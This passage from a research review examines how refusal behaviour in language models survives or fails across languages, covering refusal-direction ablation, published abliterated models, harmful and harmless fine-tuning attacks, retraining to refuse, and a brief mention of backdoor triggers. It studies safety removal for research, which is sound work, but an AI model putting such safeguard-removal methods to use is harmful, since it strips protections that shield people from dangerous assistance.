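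The Tajik direction looks unrelated to the English direction at layer 30, yet ablating it affected Belarusian refusals. A difference in depth could help to explain this, because ablation removes a direction from every layer and can interfere with refusal at a layer where the two directions do overlap. Cosine similarity at one layer is therefore a poor guide to the effect of ablation.

In Bashkir the signal peaks late, at layer 35. Whether the model refuses may already be determined by then, so the peak doesn't show that the model uses the signal. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found such a cutoff in another multilingual model, tested in Indian languages. Strengthening that model's representation of harm restored refusal in 93% of cases at layer 8 but in only 29% at layer 14. The cutoff in Qwen2.5-14B must be at a different layer, since a direction from layer 30 controls its English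 refusals, but a signal that first becomes clear after the cutoff would have little effect on whether the model refuses.

Evidence from other languages gives little support to a general shift in depth. Ifebi and colleagues measured the angle between the English representation of harm and that of 17 other languages at every layer of three smaller models. In the languages with the fewest resources, the angle stayed at about 85° to 90° from early to late layers, which means the representations were nearly unrelated. Harmful and harmless requests in these languages didn't separate better in later layers either. The study did not include Bashkir or Tajik, so Ivanova's peaks could still be real, but they could also be specific to Qwen2.5-14B.

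Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, report near-zero or negative similarities to the English direction for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in most models tested. They looked mainly at layers 14 to 24, so they could have missed a later peak. The clear exception was Swahili in a Llama model, where the similarity was 0.46. Native speakers also judged that model's refusals to be comparatively better in Swahili. The study included no ablations, so it can't show whether removing the English direction would have stopped those refusals. Ivanova's results suggest it might have, because ablating the English direction stopped most Bashkir refusals even though the similarity was close to zero.

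### Missing safety training or poor comprehension?

A model could answer most harmful requests in Bashkir because it understands them but never learned to refuse them in that language. Few developers report training their models for safety in many languages. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) examined 24 leading models whose developers had published a system report. Of these, 20 supported a wide range of languages, but only 5 reports described multilingual safety training and adversarial testing.

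Missing safety training is probably not the whole explanation. The model likely had little safety training in Belarusian, yet it refused about three quarters of the harmful requests, perhaps because Belarusian is so similar to Russian. Tajik's similarity to Persian doesn't seem to help in the same way. Aziz and colleagues found that the smaller Qwen2.5-7B refused 67.0% of harmful requests in Persian, but Ivanova's model refused only 8% in Tajik. The difference in script may be one reason. When Ifebi and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B in Hindi, it answered about 15% of harmful requests in the usual script and 99% in Latin letters.

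A model may also fail to refuse because it doesn't understand the request well enough to notice the harm. Nawal and colleagues tested comprehension by asking models to summarize in English the goal of each harmful request. The four smaller models they tested recovered 99.2% of the goals from English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% from requests in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole.

The main experiment shows that poor comprehension and weak refusal can occur separately. Each model received a harmful request with a link to a web page and could either open the page or decline. Qwen2.5-14B opened it for 40.2% of the requests in English, 68.9% in Swahili and 78.0% in Igbo. Of its answers after opening the page, 77.3% were harmful in English, 77.5% in Swahili and 55.4% in Igbo. The model therefore declined less often in both Swahili and Igbo than in English, but the share of harmful answers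 fell only in Igbo.

Across the four smaller models, the harm rate fell from 63.8% in English to 53.7% in the low-resource languages, with most of the drop on requests the models had failed to understand. The rate stayed that high partly because the web page was in English and already contained harmful material.

Poor comprehension can also cause refusals unrelated to harm. In Aziz and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones in Yoruba. In Amharic, the rates were 4.4% and 5.4% respectively. If the larger Qwen model behaves similarly in Bashkir, some of its 69 refusals before the ablation were not safety refusals. Testing it on harmless requests in Bashkir would show how many.

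Even so, a model's internal states can indicate that a request is harmful even when the model doesn't refuse it. Aziz and colleagues used a few labelled Amharic examples to calibrate a classifier that reads Qwen2.5-7B's internal states. The classifier flagged 83.6% of the harmful Amharic requests, although the unmodified model refused almost none of them.

Ivanova's last experiment, which added the English direction instead of removing it, is consistent with a similar explanation. Compliance fell from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik, so the model can refuse in both languages when the mechanism is activated strongly enough. This doesn't show that it recognizes the harm, because adding the direction would also make it more likely to refuse harmless requests. The silhouette scores are as low as 0.046 and 0.065, so poor comprehension probably explains much of the compliance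 in Bashkir and Tajik. Testing comprehension in both languages would give a firmer answer.

### How far the results extend

Ivanova tested one model in three languages, using machine-translated requests. Translation errors would affect compliance both before and after the ablation, so the change within Bashkir is more reliable than the difference between Bashkir and English. The confidence intervals account only for variation among test requests, not for errors from translation, the judge's verdicts or the choice of requests used to compute each direction.

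More recent models may also refuse more often in such languages. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026), the researchers read every reply themselves and found that translation alone rarely got a harmful answer to a harmful request. Only a DeepSeek model had an attack success rate above 10%, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. These rates are not directly comparable with Ivanova's compliance rates. But Nawal and colleagues also found that larger and commercial models recovered 60.1% to 94.7% of the harmful goals in low-resource languages, and that most of their non-harmful answers were genuine refusals. A model of this kind with open weights would be a better test of whether refusals survive in a low-resource language, because it would start with far more refusals that safety removal could eliminate.

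## Do published models with refusal removed still refuse in some languages?

Some published abliterated models give harmful answers much less often in one language than in another, but the tests so far don't show that refusals are the reason. An academic study covers two Llama models in 12 European languages, and a blog post covers three Gemma 4 models in seven languages. The average rates of harmful answers in these tests lie between 43% and 68%, whereas controlled ablation raised compliance to around 90% or more in most safety-aligned languages.

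### Two Llama models in 12 European languages

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, built a dataset called RefusEU to study how refusal training spreads from one language to another. They needed to start with models that rarely refuse, so they took two published abliterated Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and measured how often each gave a harmful reply. The test has 1,400 harmful requests in each language, 100 for each of 14 categories such as hate, privacy violations and non-violent crime. Two safety classifiers rated every reply, and GPT-4o-mini decided when they disagreed.

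The table lists attack success rates in percent, ordered by the abliterated 70B model's rate. The last column gives the share of the abliterated 8B model's replies that were in the language of the request.

| Language | 70B, unmodified | 70B, abliterated | 8B, abliterated | 8B replies in the request's language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 3.3 | 88.9 | 79.0 | 91.1 |
| English | 3.3 | 81.1 | 74.7 | 99.8 |
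| Spanish | 1.0 | 76.2 | 73.5 | 99.9 |
| Portuguese | 1.8 | 74.2 | 70.2 | 100.0 |
| Slovenian | 7.4 | 73.3 | 58.2 | 87.1 |
| Slovak | 2.4 | 72.1 | 62.1 | 73.8 |
| Czech | 2.8 | 70.1 | 58.8 | 82.1 |
| Italian | 2.3 | 66.7 | 64.3 | 98.6 |
| Latvian | 5.6 | 57.3 | 53.9 | 82.4 |
| French | 0.9 | 55.1 | 49.7 | 97.9 |
| Lithuanian | 4.9 | 50.4 | 41.9 | 90.0 |
| German | 0.4 | 49.8 | 26.2 | 88.1 |

The amount of training text in a language does not explain these gaps. Krasnodębska and colleagues class English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese as high-resource and the other six as low-resource. For the 70B model, the high-resource languages average 67.2% and the low-resource languages 68.7%. For the 8B model, the averages are 59.8% and 59.0%. In both models, Polish, a low-resource language in this grouping, has the highest rate, and German, a high-resource language, has the lowest.

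The unmodified 70B model gave harmful replies to fewer than 10% of the requests in every language, so a high starting rate doesn't explain these gaps either, though it partly explained those in Bashkir and Tajik. The paper prints two slightly different sets of figures for the unmodified models, but the 70B model's rates are below 10% in both.

The requests may explain part of the difference. PolyRefuse uses translations of the same requests in every language. For RefusEU, an AI model wrote the requests separately in each language, starting from a category, a specific offence and sometimes a style, such as slang or a false claim of authority. A model could therefore do worse on the German set because the German requests are vaguer or stranger than the Polish ones.

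### What the low German rate measures

Surviving refusals are unlikely to explain most of the German shortfall, because of how the dataset was built. Krasnodębska and colleagues had the abliterated 70B model write the harmful replies for RefusEU, and they kept a request only if at least one of the two classifiers flagged the model's reply as unsafe. The test requests come from this filtered set, so the model had already given a flagged reply to every German test request, yet its attack success rate in German was only 49.8%. Chance variation between replies could account for some of this. Disagreement between the classifiers could account for more, since the filter required only one flag, while the test counted a reply as harmful only if two of the three judges did.

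A manual check supports the second explanation. A researcher read English translations of 100 filtered replies in each language. All 100 Polish replies answered the question, and 96 were dangerous. Only 72 of the German replies answered the question, and 57 were dangerous. French and Latvian, with 63 dangerous replies each, also have low attack success rates, and the 12 languages rank in nearly the same order by number of dangerous replies as by attack success rate. The attack success rate thus seems to reflect how harmful the model's answers are at least as much as how often it answers.

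The check doesn't record how many of the other 28 German replies were refusals, but one German example in the paper was not a refusal. In it, a user posing as a federal police colonel demands to know how the model gave false financial advice, and the model thanks the colonel and says such matters need careful handling. A judge that looks for refusals would count this as compliance, but the reply gives no help with committing fraud. In an Italian example, the model treats a question about armed robbery as part of a role-playing game and offers general tips.

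The German shortfall disappears on other tests. Krasnodębska and colleagues also ran the abliterated 8B model on two collections of prompts that tend to draw toxic text. On one, its toxicity rate was 19.0% in German and between 18.1% and 20.4% in the other seven languages. On the other, it was 20.2% in German and 8.0% in English. Toxic language is a different kind of harm from help with a crime, so these tests measure refusal only indirectly. But if the model had kept a general tendency to refuse in German, its German rates should have been low here too.

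Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, counted refusals in a related model. They asked Llama 3.3 70B to translate and summarize disturbing passages from Swiss criminal rulings in German, French, Italian and English. The unmodified model refused 6.8% of the time, and a version they abliterated themselves refused 0%. The abliterated version still attached warnings to 5.1% of its outputs, down from 7.9%, so removing refusals did not remove all of its safety behavior. However, this was an easy test for German, because court work is legitimate and the unmodified model refused only 1.9% of translations into German, compared with 13.6% into French.

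### The 8B model's replies in other languages

The abliterated 8B model often replied in a different language from the request, most commonly for requests in Slovak (26%). Such replies can lower the attack success rate without being refusals, and so can poorly written replies in the right language. An AI judge scored the model's fluency on ordinary tasks at 1.5 out of 5 in Lithuanian and 1.7 in Latvian, compared with 5.0 in English.

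A reply in the wrong language can also be a refusal. The unmodified gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, almost always declined the RefusEU requests with the same English sentence, and only about 1% of its replies to German requests were in German. The share of replies in the wrong language therefore can't show how often an abliterated model still refuses. Someone has to read the replies or score them for refusal, and the RefusEU judges scored only harm.

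Replies in other languages also don't explain most of the 8B model's shortfall in German. About 12% of its replies to German requests were in another language. Even if all of these were harmless, another 62% of its replies were in German and not harmful. In Slovak, it replied in another language more than twice as often but gave harmful replies to 62% of requests. The 70B model always answered German requests in German, so language switching can't explain its harmful-reply rate of 49.8%.

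The 8B model is also a poor test of abliteration, because its publisher trained it further after the edit. According to its Hugging Face model card, *NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated*, this training was meant to recover performance lost to abliteration. On one set of benchmarks, the average fell from 55.87 to 55.06 after the edit and returned to 55.87 after the training. The card doesn't report how the training affected refusals in English or any other language. The training could have removed more refusals or brought some back.

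The paper describes this model as an abliterated Llama 3.1, but its model card compares it with Llama 3 and mentions a test with a "Llama 3" preset. If it descends from Llama 3, the unmodified Llama 3.1 8B in the study is not the model that was edited, and the difference between the two does not measure the effect of the edit. The publisher of the 70B model took the edit from an abliterated Llama 3 and applied it to Llama 3.1, according to the Hugging Face card for *Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-lorablated*. The publisher reports that the result was fully uncensored in its own tests, but says it needs a more rigorous evaluation.

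### Teaching the models to refuse again

Krasnodębska and colleagues then trained the abliterated models to refuse again, using examples in different languages. If refusal depends on the same mechanism in all languages, training on examples in one language should restore it in the others.

They used direct preference optimization, a form of fine-tuning in which each example pairs a preferred reply with a rejected one. Here the preferred reply was always a refusal and the rejected one a harmful answer to the same request. Training raises the margin

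m = ln(p′(refusal) / p(refusal)) − ln(p′(harmful) / p(harmful))

where p is the probability that the model gave to a reply before this training and p′ the probability it gives now. The English-only version used 2,889 examples. The table shows the resulting attack success rates of the 70B model, in percent.

| Languages of the examples | Number of examples | Average of 12 languages | English | Slovenian |
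|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 67.9 | 81.1 | 73.3 |
| English | 2,889 | 5.1 | 0.1 | 19.8 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 11.1 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| All 12 | 34,668 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 |

English examples alone eliminated most of the harmful replies in every language, which is evidence against each language having its own refusal mechanism. But the rate of harmful replies was still 19.8% in Slovenian, compared with 7.4% for the unmodified model. It was also 13.5% in Slovak, but only 3.2% in closely related Czech. Adding examples in five more high-resource languages lowered the Slovenian rate somewhat, but it fell below 5% only when the training included Slovenian. Those last two versions also had the most examples, so the study can't fully separate the effect of language from that of quantity.

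The paper concludes that English examples are not enough for safety in other languages. Its 70B results support this, but its 8B results suggest otherwise. English-only training reduced the 8B model's average from 59.4% to 2.5%, while training on all 12 languages reduced it to 3.5%.

The 8B figures are hard to interpret because, after the English-only training, the model answered just 23% of Slovak requests in Slovak and 45% of German requests in German. It may have learned to refuse in English whatever the language of the request. The training method also allows other kinds of reply, because it rewards only the change in the probability of a refusal relative to that of the harmful answer. If a refusal became half as probable as before and the harmful answer a hundredth as probable, the margin would be ln 0.5 − ln 0.01, or about 3.9. That counts as a large improvement, even though the model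 would be less likely to give that refusal and more likely to give some other reply, which need not be a refusal. After the same English-only training, the 70B model replied in the language of the request at least 99% of the time, so its results are easier to interpret.

Transfer in the opposite direction was weaker. When Krasnodębska and colleagues trained the 8B model only on Latvian examples, its attack success rate fell from 53.9% to 8.1% in Latvian but was still 35.0% in English and 33.0% in Polish. Training only on French left rates of 1.1% in English and 7.3% in Latvian. Both training sets had the same number of examples, so quantity doesn't explain the difference.

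The most likely reason is the model's poor command of Latvian. If it understands little of a Latvian request, it can learn to refuse requests that resemble the Latvian examples without linking refusal to harm in general. The Bashkir refusal direction, which also came from a language the model handled badly, had hardly any effect on English refusals. Still, training on the Latvian examples cut the rate of harmful answers in English by about half, from 74.7%, so even a language the model writes badly seems to have some connection to the mechanism behind English refusals. The study didn't examine the models' internal states, so its results don't show whether the training rebuilt the deleted direction or created a new route to refusal.

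### Three Gemma 4 models in seven languages

The Gemma 4 results come from a single blog post, gustipardo's *The most-jailbroken open Gemma 4 model*, which was part of a mentored project at the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub. The post tested published abliterated copies of three models that Google released in April 2026, E2B (roughly 2.3 billion effective parameters), E4B (roughly 4.5 billion) and 31B. One publisher made all three copies with the same procedure, so the comparison between sizes is fairly clean. Each copy received 100 harmful requests in English and the same requests translated into Spanish, Chinese, Portuguese, German, Arabic and Hindi.

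Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled each reply as complied, refused or partial, and only the first label counted as compliance.

| | E2B | E4B | 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean compliance, unmodified (%) | 4.1 | 10.7 | 13.1 |
| Mean compliance, abliterated (%) | 42.9 | 68.1 | 64.4 |
| Hindi, abliterated (%) | 39 | 65 | 60 |
| Most compliant language, abliterated (%) | 47 | 74 | 71 |
| Mean cosine similarity between languages | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

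The post says that the abliterated E2B still refuses most harmful requests. The model's average of 42.9% doesn't establish this, because the other 57.1% includes an unknown number of partial answers. Partial answers may be common, since Gemma 4 often starts to help and then refuses.

The shortfall also occurs in English. In the post, the most compliant languages are Spanish in E2B, Portuguese and German in E4B, and German in 31B, so English compliance can be at most 47%, 74% and 71%, respectively. The edited models did not fully comply with a large share of English requests, even though the refusal direction was derived from English. Most of the gap between these results and controlled ablation therefore needs an explanation that also applies to English.

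Hindi is the least compliant language in E2B and 31B and close to the bottom in E4B. The post takes this as evidence against the idea that languages with less training text are more vulnerable, and treats the 8-point gap between Hindi and Spanish in E2B as a clear difference. It judges gaps between languages against a standard error of about 1.8 points, but that figure belongs to an average over seven languages. For one language with 100 requests and compliance near 43%, the standard error is

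√(0.43 × 0.57 / 100) ≈ 0.05

or about 5 points. A gap of 8 points between the highest and lowest of seven languages could easily be chance. The similar result at all three sizes makes a small Hindi effect more plausible, but the same 100 translated requests produced all three. If some lost their harmful meaning in Hindi or became hard to follow, every model would have met the same flawed requests. The post did not check the translations by translating them back.

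To explain why compliance peaks in the middle size, gustipardo computed a refusal direction for each language in the unmodified models and compared the directions. The average cosine similarity is highest in E4B, where compliance is also highest. One passage in the post lists E2B as having the lowest similarity, but the post's own figures show that 31B does, at 0.27. Yet 31B complies much more than E2B, at 64.4% against 42.9%, which is the opposite of what we would expect if agreement between languages determined how well the edit works. Agreement between languages also can't explain weak results in English, where the edit doesn't have to transfer to another language.

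The similarity estimates are probably too low. In a simplified model, ablating one direction leaves a share 1 − c² of another, where c is their similarity. A similarity of 0.37 would leave 86% of the other direction, so the English edit would barely work in other languages. But in E4B, compliance rose by 55 to 64 points in every language tested. The estimates used only ten harmless requests per language, and averages of so few examples are noisy, which tends to make directions look less parallel than they are.

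### Why published models fall below controlled ablation

For Gemma 4, the removal method is the strongest candidate explanation for the difference between gustipardo's results and those of Wang and colleagues. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared several removal methods on the same models, using 972 harmful requests in English. The unmodified Gemma 4 31B refused 89.3% of them. Three edits that delete refusal directions left refusal rates of 90.1%, 67.8% and 40.4%, and a broader edit of the weights left 0.6%. Changing only the method, with the same model and language, can therefore produce a larger difference than the one between the two sets of results.

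Gemma 4 rescales each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, which can restore part of a direction that a weight edit removed. Controlled ablation while the model runs avoids this problem. When Young adjusted one edit for the rescaling, refusals fell by a further 19.9 points, but the model also lost an average of 21.4 points across five ability tests. Incomplete removal in Gemma 4 therefore has a cause unrelated to language or to a second store of harmlessness.

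Eight published models with refusal removed, based on several different models, refused only 6.4% of the English requests on average in Young's tests. When Young repeated ten removals on two smaller models with the same method, changing little besides the random starting point, refusal rates shifted by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. Gustipardo's E4B complies 25.2 points more often than E2B, a gap as large as the biggest of those shifts. The procedure behind those two copies may be less variable, but one copy of each size is weak evidence for a pattern across sizes.

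The gap between Gemma 4 and earlier results is also smaller than it looks from the headline figures. Wang and colleagues reported rates of about 90%, but these come partly from non-English directions. The English direction is the closer comparison, and according to gustipardo, several of their individual results with it fall between 70% and 90%. The abliterated E4B reached 74% in its two best languages, under a judge that gave no credit for partial answers.

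For the RefusEU models, the judge is probably more important. Their judges looked for harm, and Wang and colleagues' judge looked for refusal. The two measures already diverged in Ivanova's Belarusian results, and they diverged more in Young's main experiment, where a classifier rated just 75.1% of the edited models' non-refusals as harmful. If the same share applied to the RefusEU replies, the 70B model's average attack success rate of 67.9% would mean that it refused only about 10% of requests:

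0.679 / 0.751 ≈ 0.90

That would put it close to the controlled results. But the share must differ between languages, because the same calculation gives 66% in German and an impossible 108% in English. The main question RefusEU leaves open is whether the abliterated model refused a third of the German requests or answered more of them harmlessly. Scoring the existing German replies for refusal would answer it.

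## Does refusal trained away in one language stay away in others?

Fine-tuning a model to answer harmful requests in one language also makes it give harmful answers far more often in every other language researchers have tested. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal too, but the effect varies by language and model, and some models refuse more afterwards.

### English-only training in 2023

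Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) reported the earliest of these results in *Shadow Alignment*. They fine-tuned eight chat models on a small set of harmful English requests with answers, then tested two of them, Meta's LLaMA-2-13B and the Chinese model Baichuan 2-13B, on 200 questions translated into Chinese and French. Because some replies opened with a refusal and then answered anyway, the researchers checked replies by hand after an automatic filter. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model broke its safety rules.

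| Model and language | Before | After | Normalized effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, English | 0.0 | 99.5 | 1.00 |
| LLaMA-2, Chinese | 19.5 | 98.5 | 0.98 |
| LLaMA-2, French | 19.0 | 92.5 | 0.91 |
| Baichuan 2, English | 19.0 | 99.5 | 0.99 |
| Baichuan 2, Chinese | 7.0 | 88.0 | 0.87 |
| Baichuan 2, French | 17.5 | 97.0 | 0.96 |

The paper's text gives LLaMA-2's starting rates in Chinese and French as 19.0% and 17.5%, but its table lists these as the two models' French rates.

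The test questions concerned illegal activity, hate speech and malware, none of which appeared in the training data. The training therefore changed something more general than the models' answers to particular questions. Its effect also carried over to short conversations. The models still worked in other languages. On a multilingual question-answering test, LLaMA-2's score fell from 27.6 to 27.3 and Baichuan 2's from 26.1 to 23.0.

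Baichuan 2 refused more reliably in Chinese than in English before the English training. Afterwards, 24 of the 200 Chinese questions still got no violating answer, compared with one in English. Some of its Chinese refusals may have depended on something in the model that the English training did not change, but one model is weak evidence for that.

### Training in one language at a time

In *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024) varied the language of both the training data and the test. They used Qwen-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and nine languages: English, French, Italian, Russian, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi, Bengali and Tagalog. Training in any one of these languages made harmful replies much more frequent in all the others.

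The rates after English-only training, in percent, show how evenly the effect spread:

| | English | Italian | Chinese | Arabic | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2, before | 0.0 | 6.1 | 0.0 | 3.4 | 9.0 |
| Qwen-2, after | 50.8 | 50.2 | 48.6 | 42.5 | 40.0 |
| Llama-3.1, before | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 9.5 |
| Llama-3.1, after | 60.0 | 58.4 | 59.7 | 55.2 | 57.4 |

In Llama, the five languages ended up within 5 points of each other. The spread was wider in Qwen, where Bengali rose by 31 points and English by 51. Part of that gap may come from damage to the model's Bengali. On a multilingual knowledge test, Qwen's Bengali score fell from 50.5 to 42.0 after English training, and by about as much after Italian or Chinese training. Its scores in English and Chinese rose slightly. Llama's scores in English, French, Hindi and Tagalog changed by 1.2 points or less, although its Tagalog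 score of about 32 was already close to the 25 expected from guessing.

These rates are much lower than those of Yang and colleagues, but the remaining replies weren't all refusals. Poppi and colleagues counted a reply as harmful only if two AI judges both rated it harmful, so the rest include refusals, harmless answers, broken replies and cases on which the judges disagreed. In Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, a preliminary report on requests that mix two languages, about 44% to 45% of a multilingual model's replies were neither refusals nor harmful answers after harmful fine-tuning in English. The model answered in the wrong language, translated the request or wrote nonsense. Before any fine-tuning, a judge that sorted replies only into safe and harmful would have rated 96% of them safe, although the model refused only 66% of the requests. Requests in a single language probably confuse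 models less.

Newer models do not seem much more resistant to tampering. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models against nine kinds of tampering, including multilingual fine-tuning, and every model became highly harmful under at least one.

### The search for shared weights

To explain the spread, Poppi and colleagues tried to find the weights responsible. They scored each weight by

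importance = |change in the weight × slope of the error|

The change is how far training moved the weight. The slope is how fast the error changes as the weight changes, and the error is low when the model gives a harmful answer a high probability. With invented numbers, a weight that moved by 0.02 where the slope is 5 scores 0.02 × 5 = 0.10, while a weight that moved further, by 0.05, where the slope is 1 scores only 0.05.

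The slope depends on the language of the harmful text, so the researchers scored the weights of a single fine-tuned model once using English text and once using Arabic. They kept the top fifth of the weights in each language and measured the overlap. Two random selections of that size would share 20% of their weights.

In Qwen trained on English, 90.5% of the weights selected for English were also selected for Italian, 71.4% for Chinese, 67.7% for Bengali and 61.5% for Arabic. In Llama trained on English, the overlap was 98.9% with each of four other languages. When the researchers trained Llama on French or Hindi, the overlap was only 66.7% to 71.2%, possibly because Llama processes other languages in an English-centred way.

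The method itself produces some overlap, since all the selections for one model use the same weight changes. Poppi and colleagues controlled for this with a selection based on harmless text, which shared about 36% of its weights with the harmful selection in Qwen and about 50% in Llama. The overlap between languages is clearly higher. However, the harmful texts were translations of one another, while the harmless text had different content, so shared subject matter could explain some of the difference.

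A more direct test copied only the weights common to all five languages from the fine-tuned model into the original. Harmful replies rose to between 20.0% and 31.7% in Qwen and between 23.8% and 41.3% in Llama, depending on the language. These rates are 40% to 75% of those after full training. The weights also raised harmful replies in Turkish, which was not used to select them, from 2.9% to 19.4% in a Llama model that other developers had adapted to Turkish.

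These weights are enough to cause part of the damage but are not necessary for it. When the researchers froze them and repeated the training, other weights changed instead, and copying those into the original model had a similar effect. In Qwen, for example, the English rate was 30.5% with the new weights and 31.7% with the old ones. The method therefore finds places where training can undo refusal, which are not necessarily where the model stores it.

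Overlap also predicts behaviour imperfectly. In the 2025 published version of their paper, Poppi and colleagues note that Qwen trained on Chinese gave more harmful replies in English than in Chinese. They suggest that the judges' sensitivity may differ between languages, or that Chinese training may leave more of the model's original restraint intact in Chinese.

### Harmless training data in nine languages

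Many developers fine-tune a model for an ordinary purpose, without meaning to remove its refusals. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects refusal in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*. They wrote harmless English examples with the help of an AI model and translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They trained six small models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on one language at a time. They then gave each model 440 harmful requests in English and the same requests in its training language, using translations that native speakers had corrected.

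The table gives compliance rates in percent, before and after training, for the smallest model of each family. The rates after training are averages over three runs.

| Model | Training language | English requests | Requests in the training language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2 → 65.5 | (same) |
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2 → 72.0 | 17.7 → 60.3 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2 → 76.8 | 16.6 → 42.0 |
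| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5 → 38.4 | (same) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5 → 49.5 | 13.2 → 25.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5 → 50.5 | 23.0 → 13.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2 → 69.8 | (same) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2 → 72.5 | 65.7 → 43.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2 → 36.5 | 42.3 → 4.8 |

Training in Hindi made Llama comply more in English and refuse more in Hindi. Among the larger models, Gemma-3-4B hardly changed after training in English. Training in other languages generally made it refuse more in English, but training in Portuguese made it comply with four times as many requests in Portuguese. A developer who tested the Portuguese-trained model only in English would have missed this increase.

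Hawkins and colleagues conclude that training in other languages usually amplifies the effect of English training, but they compare ratios, which tend to be larger when the starting rate is low. Gemma-3-1B's compliance rose 3.4-fold in Portuguese after Portuguese training and 2.2-fold in English after English training. In this case, the two kinds of training removed about the same share of refusals, with normalized effects of 0.52 and 0.51.

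The study tested each model only in English and in its training language, so it can't show whether Hindi training would also have changed refusals in Greek.

### Which explanations for the uneven drift were tested?

Hawkins and colleagues tested several explanations for these differences, including that training damages a model's general ability. This fits Qwen3-0.6B, which also answered fewer harmless requests after training, so its apparent gain in safety is probably a loss of competence. In the other models, scores on a short knowledge test had no consistent relationship with compliance.

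The strength of the training affects the drift, but a milder version still changed compliance in all three of the smallest models. It reversed one result, with Llama's compliance in Hindi rising slightly, from 23.0% to 25.3%, instead of falling.

The amount of text available in a language only partly predicted the outcome. For the smallest Gemma and Llama models, training in a higher-resource language was associated with a larger relative rise in compliance in that language. The researchers found no significant relationship in the other models, or in any model's responses to English requests. These results don't fit easily with earlier work cited by Ifebi and colleagues, in which training on harmless data in low-resource languages was enough to make a model comply with harmful requests.

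Poor translations may account for some of the Irish results. Native speakers judged 17% of the sampled Irish training examples inaccurate, compared with 2% or less in every other language. In the other languages, translation quality had no clear relationship with the results.

The last test looked inside the models. The researchers computed a refusal direction from English requests before and after training and measured how far it had moved:

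Δr = r(after) − r(before)

English training caused the largest shift in five of the six models but often changed compliance the least, so a larger shift did not always do more damage to refusal. In the two Llama models, small shifts went with the largest rises in compliance, while in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B they went with more refusal. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that model families differ in how they respond to the uncertainty that a small shift creates. Their data show only a correlation across nine training languages per model, and they did not move the direction themselves to test the effect.

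### Why harmful training spreads more evenly

A likely reason is that every harmful example pushes the model the same way, from refusing towards answering. Harmless examples contain no harmful requests, so any effect on refusal is a side effect. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) similarly states that harmless fine-tuning removes part of a model's refusal behaviour but does not explicitly teach it to produce harmful answers.

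In a simplified model, the change in a language's tendency to refuse has two parts:

change = shared push + language-specific push

Suppose a typical harmful request starts 2 units above the refusal threshold in every language, and training adds a shared push plus a language-specific push between −2 and +2. If harmful training adds a shared push of −10, the request ends up between −10 and −6, and the model answers it in every language. If harmless training adds a shared push of only −1, the request ends up between −1 and 3, so the model answers it in some languages and refuses it in others, sometimes more firmly than before. Harmful training can therefore affect refusal evenly across languages and harmless training unevenly, even if the model stores refusal the same way in both cases.

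Nobody has tested this account directly, which would require training one model on equal amounts of harmful and harmless data and comparing the results in the same languages. The existing studies differ in their models as well as their data, and very small models may be less stable. Model size probably doesn't fully explain the uneven effects, since Hawkins and colleagues also saw them in a limited test of models with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

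The effects of deliberate training do not always carry over to other languages, either. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) trained three models to misbehave when a request contained a particular trigger. The behaviour appeared in none of 24 tests in languages other than the training language, although an earlier study had reported success rates above 90% on different models. The removal of refusal spreads more dependably, perhaps because refusal already exists in many languages beforehand, whereas a trigger is an arbitrary new association.

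### What training and ablation imply about shared storage

Ablation provides more specific evidence than fine-tuning that languages share a refusal mechanism, because it removes one known direction. Fine-tuning could weaken a shared mechanism, or it could create a general tendency to answer that outweighs a separate mechanism in each language. Either would produce the similar rates across languages that Poppi and colleagues found, and their freezing experiment shows that training can produce the same result in more than one way.

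Safety training also spreads across languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that training in 43 languages carried over to 16 that were not in the training data. This result, like the return of refusals in the RefusEU models, is easier to explain if languages share at least part of the process that leads from a harmful request to a refusal. This result doesn't show whether they also share the recognition of harm.

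Fine-tuning can produce more harmful answers than ablation without transferring any better to other languages. In *Latent-space Attacks for Refusal Evasion in Language Models* (2026), removing a direction derived from English gave average harmful-reply rates of only 17.8% in Italian and 15.8% in Chinese across 13 models, though according to the paper, difficult requests and translated replies may have lowered these rates. The corresponding rates for Qwen-2 after English fine-tuning were 50.2% and 48.6%. The models and judges differ, but the methods also have different effects. Harmful fine-tuning trains a model to write harmful answers, while ablation only removes its tendency to refuse.

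## Do models stripped of refusal start refusing again during a conversation?

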